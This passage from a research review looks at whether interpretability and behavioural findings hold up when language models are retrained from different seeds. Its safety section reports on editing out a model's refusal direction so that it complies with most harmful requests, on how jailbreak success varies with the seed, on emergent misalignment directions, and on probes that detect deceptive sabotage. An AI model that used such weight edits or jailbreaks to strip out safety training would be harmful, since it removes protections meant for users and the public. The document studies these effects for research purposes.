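Here, a is the edge's activation and g₁ to g_K are the gradients. In a real model, each edge carries many numbers, so the program adds up their scores. It then averages each edge's score over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit.

### The same model, a different circuit

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026) that a circuit found this way is an estimate from a sample of prompts and should come with a measure of uncertainty. When a network contains several equally valid circuits, as in the XOR example, no number of prompts can single one out. They instead measured how much the reported circuit changes when the prompts or settings change.

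The experiments used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: subject–verb agreement, choosing a year later than one in the prompt, and working out which of two people receives something. The measure of overlap was the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

For example, suppose two circuits have 25 edges each and share 18. Together they have 32 different edges (18 shared and 7 unique to each), so the index is 18/32 = 0.56, even though each circuit shares 72% of its edges with the other. Differences in size also lower the index. If a 50-edge circuit contains all of a 25-edge circuit, the index is only 0.5.

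| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling old prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones. Resampling with replacement repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals, and this reduced variety may be part of the reason. The paraphrasing test also left out subject–verb agreement. These figures show that circuits vary, but they are a poor guide to which kind of change affects circuits most.

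Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, some settings reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to below 0.1, but these circuits were tiny. The lowest overlap on the year task, 0.086, was between circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared 3. Even if the larger circuit had contained all 10, the overlap would have been only 0.36. On the task about two people, the circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were poor explanations of its behaviour.

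Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of edges in GPT-2 small exactly, instead of estimating them with EAP, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. EAP added noise, often raising the standard deviation above the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard deviation to about 5% of the mean for exact measurements and 10% for EAP, but edges close to the cut-off could still enter or leave the circuit.

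Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges.

### Noise in the scores, the prompts and the metric

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces some of the variation to a flaw in EAP-IG, which gives every step along the path equal weight even if the edge's activation changes much more in some steps than in others. The paper's alternative, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step.

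Suppose the output rises by 1 as an edge's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The activation is 0 for the corrupted prompt and 4 for the clean one, so the edge's true effect is 1. The activation goes from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and from 1 to 4 in the second.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| EAP, with the gradient at the clean prompt | 4 × 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, two steps | 4 × (1 + 0)/2 | 2 |
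| CEAP, two steps | 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 | 1 |

Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and searched for a circuit using each sample. The circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. Some of the variation between samples is therefore avoidable.

Changes in a task's wording are harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because the number of possible templates is unlimited. Méloux and colleagues' 0.80 for paraphrased prompts does not necessarily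 contradict this, because it comes from circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also argues that averaging can mix several mechanisms into one circuit. It proposes grouping the examples first and finding a circuit for each group. In one case in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on three-operand problems also worked on two-operand problems, but the circuit found on two-operand problems worked only on those.

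Finally, a circuit can look very bad on particular prompts because of how researchers score it. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as

|1 − (effect in the circuit) / (effect in the full model)|

where the effect is how far the output shifts between the corrupted and clean prompts. If the full model shifts by 0.50 and the circuit by 0.40, unfaithfulness is 0.2. If they shift by 0.01 and 0.11, the gap is still 0.10, but unfaithfulness is 10. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually came from prompts on which the full model itself barely responded.

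### Circuits with different edges can work equally well

Researchers often take low overlap between circuits as evidence that a model uses different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task. The prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and the model has to continue with D. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models using ACDC, a program that removes an edge if doing so hardly changes the output.

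Even circuits extracted with words of the same frequency differed a lot, especially in the largest model. The average overlap (Jaccard index) between circuits from repeated searches was 0.795 in Pythia-70M and 0.385 in Pythia-1.4B. The overlap between circuits for words of different frequencies was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower. Yet a circuit found with one set of prompts was almost exactly as accurate on another set from the same frequency range.

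The edges that seemed specific to one frequency range also helped with the others. In Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions (four frequency ranges and a mixture). Adding the edges found in only one condition raised accuracy by 0.76 on that condition and by 0.73 on the rest. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

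The common core contains the parts we would expect for copying, which is further evidence that the circuits use one mechanism, since equal accuracy alone wouldn't prove it. In Pythia-1.4B, the core includes all 25 heads that showed the attention pattern of an induction head. Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to use different components for copying a word after one cue and recalling a memorised answer after another. In the six models where direct tests confirmed this separation, their method detected differences in both the structure and function of the circuits.

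The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides such differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. Doing this raised the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B's common core by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

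These results weaken Wu and colleagues' argument that low overlap between templates means the model uses different algorithms. The near-total lack of overlap between their two groups is still hard to explain as noise. They also report a case where applying one prompt's circuit to another pushed the model towards the wrong verb, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. Testing each template's circuit on the other templates would be more informative.

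### When stable heads were an artefact of tie-breaking

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits in two transformers trained to predict the next step of short logical proofs. One was an ordinary model, and training had forced 75% of the weights to zero in the other. The paper's July 2026 abstract reported low overlap between edges but stable sets of attention heads. This would have fitted the idea that the main components persist while the connections between them vary.

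The revised paper overturns the result for heads. Sheng and Fu compared the ten highest-scoring heads in each model and found an average Jaccard index of 0.67. But many heads had identical scores, and the program broke ties in numerical order, so it tended to choose heads with the same numbers in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.03. A separate analysis without ties gave 0.006, about what we would expect by chance.

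The two models may still have the same mechanism, because comparing heads by number can miss two heads that do the same job in different positions. Sheng and Fu's comparison of edges is less vulnerable to this problem, since they grouped edges by layer and type of component rather than by head number. The overlap between the ten highest-scoring groups was 0.16, almost the same as a random baseline of 0.155.

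The overlap between repeated extractions on one model is weak evidence that the extraction is repeatable. It was 0.78 to 0.80, far above 0.16, but the random baseline for this comparison in the sparse model was 0.75 to 0.77. A baseline can be this high when there are barely more than ten groups to choose from. The rankings of the groups did agree better than chance.

### Test the method before comparing training runs

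Researchers can avoid many of these mistakes by testing in this order:

1. Repeat the analysis on one model. For an SAE, this means training it again from a new seed. For a circuit, it means resampling the prompts and trying other reasonable settings.
2. Calculate the overlap expected by chance, and break any ties at random.
3. If the results differ, check whether the difference matters. Run each circuit on the other's prompts, keeping only the selected edges, and include a case where the mechanisms are known to differ.
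4. Apply the same procedure to a retrained model, after matching its heads and neurons to those of the original. Only disagreement beyond what the first step produced is evidence that retraining changed the model.

Suppose repeated circuit searches on each of two models give an average Jaccard index of 0.56. If circuits from different models overlap by 0.53 after matching, there is little evidence that retraining changed the circuit. An overlap of 0.20 would be much stronger evidence of a difference, if the matching was good. Fly researchers similarly compare the two sides of one brain, or the results of two synapse detectors on one fly, before interpreting differences between animals.

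A researcher can align two models' activations and apply one SAE to both, as McCann did, but this can only find features that the SAE learned. Training several SAEs on each model takes more computation but gives features in both models the same chance of being found.

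## Do retrained models behave alike?

Internal differences between retrained models matter most if the models also behave differently. Researchers can compare the models' average scores, check whether they give the same answer to each question, or test them on inputs unlike their training data. Models often look similar on one of these comparisons but not on another.

Average scores are the least informative measure of whether two models behave alike. Two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly could miss the same questions or entirely different ones. If they miss different ones, exactly one model is right on 40% of the questions.

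### A hundred fine-tuning runs of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to classify whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final classifier.

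On 9,815 ordinary test pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on only about 72%.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a diagnostic set designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that two sentences with the same words mean the same thing. Guessing gives 50% on HANS. In these examples, the first sentence never implies the second:

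| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

A researcher with only one of these models could have concluded that BERT ignores word order completely, or that it usually handles the first kind of sentence correctly. All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT weights, so McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining too would produce even more variation.

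### When the training data leave the answer open

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in general terms. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. These models may behave differently on other data, and their held-out scores give no reason to prefer one over another.

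They distinguish this from cases in which the training data favour a bad rule, where we'd expect every run to fail in the same way. The HANS results seem to include both kinds of failure. Nearly every run failed on the passive sentences in the last row, but the runs differed widely on the other two kinds of sentence.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed.

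| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across runs | How often two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ordinary test) | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 16% |
| ImageNet, heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | – |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 points | 51% |

The spread in scores across runs was more than 20 times larger on pixelated images than on ordinary ones, and a run's score on ordinary images barely predicted its scores on corrupted ones. On ObjectNet, the runs had nearly the same average score but disagreed on about half the images. Low accuracy explains some of that disagreement, because each image has many possible wrong labels and two models that are both wrong can give different ones.

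The same study pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds affected how much the models relied on gender stereotypes. The pretraining seed also affected results on diagnostic tests like the one McCoy and colleagues used.

### Some of the spread comes from the test

Two equally good runs can get different scores because a test has a limited number of questions and each run happens to get different ones right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this chance variation from real differences in quality. It reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases.

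| | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of test error | 0.80 points | 2.24 points |
| Estimated standard deviation with an unlimited test | 0.21 points | 2.08 points |

Most of the apparent difference between runs of the smaller model would vanish on a longer test, because the runs that did best on one set of questions were hardly better than average on another. Most of the difference between runs of the larger model would remain.

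### Fifty runs of Pythia

The studies above cover image classifiers and fine-tuned models. For language models trained from scratch, the main public resource is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which adds 45 training runs to five existing Pythia runs. The 50 runs cover ten seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 saved checkpoints over 143,000 training steps.

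Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds of the same size, with two exceptions. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was about 0.5 from step 10,000 until the end of training. On a question with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Kappa was higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models had barely begun to answer better than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the models were all choosing the same wrong answers at first.

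Probes trained to detect seven kinds of linguistic information in the models, such as parts of speech, names and sentiment, began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off around step 10,000. This held at every model size, with little difference between seeds. The runs therefore come to contain similar information at similar times. Each model had its own probes, so the models may still encode that information differently.

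### How two runs stood out

To find unusual runs, van der Wal and colleagues looked for final scores more than two standard deviations from the average for each model size, using the four tests on which every model beat chance. They identified seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. The rule is crude with only ten runs, because bad runs increase the standard deviation used to judge them. If eight runs had the same score and the other two tied at any lower score, those two would be only about two standard deviations below the average.

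However, two other signs support the result. These two runs were the only ones whose training loss suddenly spiked. They also stood out in "training maps", which sort a run's checkpoints into five states by statistics of its weights, such as their size and variance. The other runs passed through the states in order, but these two skipped a state and later returned to an earlier one.

The two runs began to look unusual on the maps well before their scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final scores reliably, which is too late to save much computation. Among the 410-million-parameter models, the time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final scores, mostly by separating the failed runs from the rest. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because a regression on five states and ten runs would explain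 about 44% of the variation by chance.

Even without the two outliers, the 410-million-parameter runs changed state at less consistent times than the runs of smaller models. So the stability of small models may not carry over to larger ones.

### Shared phases of learning

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the probabilities that models give to words in ordinary sentences and found strong agreement. They trained six seeds each of a transformer and two other kinds of language model, Mamba and RWKV, for 4,000 steps. They also analysed existing Pythia and GPT-2 runs, for a total of 1,418 checkpoints.

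All the models went through the same phases. Their predictions first followed how common each word is overall, then how often it appears after the previous word, and then after the previous two, three and four words. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of the newly trained models had an overall correlation of at least 0.93, even between different architectures.

The high correlation across thousands of words is compatible with the moderate agreement on multiple-choice questions. The correlation is high because the models agree on which words are far more likely than others, but a multiple-choice answer can depend on a tiny difference between two options. If one model gives two options log-probabilities of −8.0 and −8.2, and another gives them −8.3 and −8.1, the models choose different answers even though the values are close.

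### Abilities that appear suddenly

Some abilities seem to appear abruptly once models reach a certain size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that this can happen when models of the same size, trained in separate runs, either learn the ability or don't, and the chance of learning it rises gradually with size.

Suppose models of four increasing sizes have a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of success. If a researcher trains one model of each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, which looks like a threshold between the second and third sizes. Another researcher using different seeds might see the jump elsewhere.

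Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly, but the most common score jumped. There was a real minimum size, since models with only one layer never succeeded, but some runs succeeded at sizes where most still failed.

Zhao and colleagues' clearest example of a misleading average comes from English questions. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, a model has to move "will", the main clause's auxiliary, to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary instead produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The researchers trained small language models on question examples that fit both rules, using 80 seeds for each setting, then tested them on sentences where only the correct rule works.

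In one setting, the mean accuracy was 68.8%, but individual runs clustered near 0% and 100%. We would get the same mean if 55 runs always used the correct rule and 25 never did, so it describes neither group. In a different setting, three-layer models clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently, so an average near 70% did describe a typical run.

Other researchers have argued that sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis using a continuous measure of error and still found separate clusters.

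Another test of the idea used Qwen2.5, a family of larger language models. The last attention layer and the output layer were randomised 80 times, and training continued from there, rather than from scratch, on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 10% multiple-choice data, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently scored around 25% or higher. The split was mostly between models that had relearned the answer format and models that hadn't, so it is weak evidence of differences in knowledge.

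Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar pattern in the PolyPythias runs. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, all ten seeds learned the ability at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some never did at smaller sizes. Among the runs that learned it, the ability appeared at very different points in training. Most of these results come from a single prompt per task, although Baherwani and colleagues report that the findings also hold with more prompts.

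### Larger models and newer fine-tuning runs

Because pretraining is expensive, researchers rarely pretrain large models more than once. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a group that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds, but the intermediate checkpoints are not public. Other recent evidence comes from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

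- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Scores on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order stayed the same and only the starting weights changed. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, were relatively stable.
- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training briefly on artificial data first helps a 3-billion-parameter model. Across three seeds, the effect on each category of practical task was always in the same direction. On a grammar test, it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the score without the extra training varied by 1.6 points. A single pair of runs could therefore have supported either conclusion about grammar.

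*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that varying only the seed in fine-tuning produced about twice as much variance as the limited number of test questions did. If the two sources are independent, the total variance is three times the test variance alone, so an error bar that reflects only the number of questions should be about 1.7 times (√3) as wide. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the pretraining seed affected which prompts got past a model's safety training much more than the fine-tuning seed did.

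### Can internal differences predict behaviour?

Researchers have tested this most directly on the 100 BERT models. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took pairs of these models and blended their weights:

blended weights = α × (weights of model A) + (1 − α) × (weights of model B)

They varied α from 0 to 1 and measured the blend's error on ordinary MNLI examples. If two models each have an error of 0.5 and the halfway blend does too, they lie in the same "basin" of low error. If the blend's error rises to 0.8 instead, a barrier separates them.

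The models formed two groups with barriers between them. One group tended to use sentence structure, and the other mostly treated sentences as unordered collections of words. Juneja and colleagues used only ordinary examples to find the groups, but group membership still helped predict how well a model did on HANS. They found similar groups in models fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases.

Juneja and colleagues found that the BERT models near the boundary between the groups behaved in an intermediate way, and that the groups also differed somewhat on the ordinary test. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) therefore goes a little too far when it describes sorting the models by basin and by HANS score as essentially equivalent. Blending these models works partly because they share a pretrained starting point. For models trained from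 scratch, a researcher would first have to match up their neurons.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers from scratch to judge strings of brackets in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* On the training data, a model could be right either by checking that there were as many opening as closing brackets or by checking that they nested properly. The two rules give different answers for the string ")(", which has one of each bracket but is not properly nested.

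Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that tracked nesting on ordinary strings. Models with such heads were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. The 270 models also differed in depth, number of heads and weight decay, which affect the rule a model learns. But the link held separately for two-layer and three-layer models, and attention patterns helped predict which rule a model applied even after accounting for these settings.

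The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues forced the heads to attend equally to all earlier positions, models with one kind of nesting head got worse at applying the nesting rule, but models with a more common kind got better. They also found an attention pattern that predicted behaviour in 79 small language models trained to form English questions, but disrupting it left the models' behaviour essentially unchanged. An internal feature can therefore help predict what a model will do even when intervening on it is not a useful way to change that behaviour. In flies, by contrast, silencing the dorsal cluster neurons removed the link between wiring and walking.

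Models can also differ internally with no visible effect on ordinary performance, as Bali and colleagues found when they changed the optimizer. But the BERT models performed similarly on their ordinary test and still differed on unusual inputs, so the optimizer result doesn't rule out such differences.

Baherwani and colleagues provide causal evidence from language models trained from scratch. They took the checkpoint just before a Pythia model gained an ability and gave 16 of its heads their attention patterns from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the ability, so the model had lacked it largely because it lacked those attention patterns. But both checkpoints came from the same training run. A stronger test of differences between runs would match the heads of a model that never learned the task to those of one that did, then give the first model the second's attention patterns.

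## Which safety-related findings have been repeated across training runs?

Safety researchers use directions and probes inside language models to predict or control whether the models refuse harmful requests, deceive users or misbehave when their input contains a hidden trigger. Many of these tools have worked in more than one model, but those models may come from separate fine-tuning runs of one base model, separate pretraining runs on the same data, or different families, such as Qwen and Gemma. Some studies repeat only the analysis, for example by fitting many probes to one unchanged model.

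Success on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others. Researchers nearly always refit their tools for each model family, so a change of family isn't simply a harder version of a change of seed. A method works again after refitting if the same procedure finds a new direction that works in the new model, while a direction transfers unchanged if the numbers computed in one model also work in another. A company that retrains its model can keep using its old probe only if the probe transfers unchanged.

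### The refusal direction

The refusal direction is a model's average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones, at one layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that editing a model's weights so that no component can write along this direction makes the model answer many requests it would normally refuse. They replicated the result in 13 open chat models, but computed a separate direction for each.

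Chang and colleagues tested refusal directions across pretraining runs. They started with three 1-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on the same data with different seeds. They gave four copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 12 models.

The method worked again in all 12 models. They complied with 22% to 30% of plainly harmful requests before the edit and 80% to 98% after it. Removing a random direction changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. Refitting the method took some care because the best layer and position differed between models. In five models, no candidate direction passed all the standard checks, so Chang and colleagues dropped one check.

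The directions themselves were specific to each pretraining run. At a fixed layer and position, directions from two fine-tuning runs of the same base model had an average cosine similarity of 0.95. For directions from two pretraining runs, the average was −0.02, about what we would expect if they were unrelated.

Chang and colleagues then removed one model's direction from another model and compared the effect with removing the second model's own direction. For example, removing one model's own direction raised its compliance from 23% to 95%, or by 72 points. When they instead removed a rotated direction taken from another pretraining run, compliance rose to 80%, or by 57 points, which is 0.79 of the first increase.

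| Direction removed | Average share of the full effect | Range over 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| From another fine-tuning run of the same base model, unchanged | 1.01 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| From another pretraining run, unchanged | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| From another pretraining run, after rotation | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.20 |
| From another pretraining run, after a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts | 0.04 | −0.12 to 0.29 |

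McCann moved steering vectors between Pythia training runs but did not test them with rotation. The unrotated vectors disturbed the other runs' output, whereas deleting the unrotated refusal directions did almost nothing. This is probably because deleting a direction that a model barely uses leaves it nearly unchanged, while adding a large vector in an arbitrary direction makes its activations unusual.

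Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can make another run's direction work in a model, but they don't conclude that the rotated direction is the same one the model already had. About half of the activations used to fit the rotation came from the chat template, the fixed text around every prompt. For one of the three base models, leaving those activations out cut the cosine similarity between the rotated direction and the model's own from over 0.9 to between 0.12 and 0.30. Rotated directions closer to the model's own also didn't reliably work better.

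The runs also differed in which jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) worked on them. Chang and colleagues tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on 150 models and correlated the models' compliance rates prompt by prompt, correcting for sampling noise. The average correlation was 0.984 for fine-tuning runs of one base model, 0.811 for different pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. When they pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, the average correlation between models from different runs was 0.844, much lower than for fine-tuning runs that shared a base model. The two new runs diverged even on the same hardware, because of the rounding variation that a seed doesn't control.

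The refusal direction accounts for part of this variation. Chang and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved a model along its refusal direction, then edited the model's activations to match the value from a different pretraining run. This raised the correlation between the two models' compliance rates from about 0.82 to about 0.90. Fine-tuning runs of one base model correlate at 0.984, so the edit closed about half of the gap (0.08 out of 0.164). Assigning the same values to the wrong prompts made the models less alike.

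A direction can also recur because of a flaw in the data used to find it. Chang and colleagues computed a "harm direction" from the same instructions, but at each instruction's last token. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the identity of that token explained at least 97% of the variation along the direction. The harmful instructions ended in a word 84% of the time, compared with 19% for the harmless ones, so the direction probably reflected how the instructions ended. Readings from pairs of these runs had a correlation of 0.99, so checking only for recurrence would have missed the flaw.

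Refusal directions can be transferred between architectures with a fitted map. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, did this both ways for three pairs of models. When they mapped a direction from Mamba to Mistral, a transformer, and removed it there, 60% of attacks succeeded, compared with 27% for a random control. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found in three model families that probes transferred better from safety refusals to refusals caused by missing knowledge than the other way round. This remained true when the researchers reversed the order of the two fine-tuning stages. These experiments test whether the result holds across fine-tuning recipes and model families, but not across pretraining seeds.

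### Why a shared base model makes agreement easier

Fine-tuning runs from the same base model inherit its internal layout, so researchers can compare directions number by number and attention heads by position. The runs also inherit the same features. If pretraining has already produced a direction for harmful advice, two fine-tuning runs on harmful data can both strengthen it without having to learn anything new.

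The measurement can exaggerate the agreement further. Suppose researchers run the same harmful and harmless answers through two fine-tuned models and, in each model, subtract the average activations for one set from those for the other. Most of the difference may already exist in the base model, because the two sets of answers are about different things. If the base model contributes a vector of length 3, and each fine-tuning run adds a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to it and to the other run's vector, the two results have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The directions look almost identical even though fine-tuning added something unrelated in each model. Subtracting the base model's difference first would reveal this.

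### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour caused by narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues discovered it when models fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers have since produced it in many models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Similar overall rates are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning changed two models in the same way.

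Several studies repeat the fine-tuning with new seeds, mainly to get a more reliable average. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports the mean of three runs for each experiment, which doesn't show how much the results vary between seeds. It also found that changing the score threshold for misaligned answers changed the misalignment rates but not the general pattern before and after fine-tuning.

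In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task to look for exceptions to emergent misalignment. They found no strong runs that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned on other questions. This makes it less likely that the effect depends on one particular schedule, but it doesn't measure how much results vary between seeds.

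The best-known finding about model internals is that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets have similar misalignment directions. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, and that they could use a direction from one fine-tuned model to suppress misaligned behavior in another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a wider range of data, including insecure code and advice rewritten as code.

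| Base model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
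| Qwen | Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences rewritten as code | −0.12 |

Each row compares fine-tuned versions of the same base model, which makes agreement easier but doesn't guarantee it. The mismatch also changed the effect of an intervention. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that a safety intervention can backfire when researchers move it between fine-tuned versions of the same model.

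Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the agreement extends to attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct once on each of three datasets: medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They then placed each fine-tuned head's output in the base model and measured how far it moved the activations towards the misalignment direction. Of the 368 candidate heads, the same three ranked in the top five for all three models. If each top five were chosen at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be about one in a thousand.

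They also replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the base model's outputs while it answered nine test questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 39% | 23% | 34% |
| Financial advice | 51% | 13% | 55% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 42% | 11% | 43% |

When Haseeb and Tahir swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between the fine-tuned models, the replacements recovered 59% to 119% of the original heads' average effect on which answers the model preferred. This is good evidence that the heads function similarly in these three models, but weaker evidence of a general circuit for misalignment. All three datasets contain bad advice in a similar format, and Li and colleagues found high agreement between directions for data of that kind. Haseeb and Tahir also computed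 all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, written by the medical model, so part of the similarity may come from the base model. Because they did only one run per dataset, they can't tell how much the top five heads would change with a new fine-tuning seed.

No one seems to have tested whether emergent misalignment recurs when a model is pretrained again with a new seed and fine-tuned on the same harmful data. One finding that might carry over is from Li and colleagues, who found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that the base model represents as similar to the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and misbehavior averaged −0.73. If a new pretraining run rotated the activations, the distances between them would stay the same, so this relationship could hold even if the misalignment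 direction changed.

### Probes and persona vectors

A deception probe uses a model's activations to tell whether the model is being deceptive or honest. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested such probes in the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 families. In scenarios where a model might secretly sabotage a task, most probes for the largest Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models scored above 0.90. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Almost every probe did better in larger models of these two families. The method therefore works across families and sizes, at least in those scenarios.

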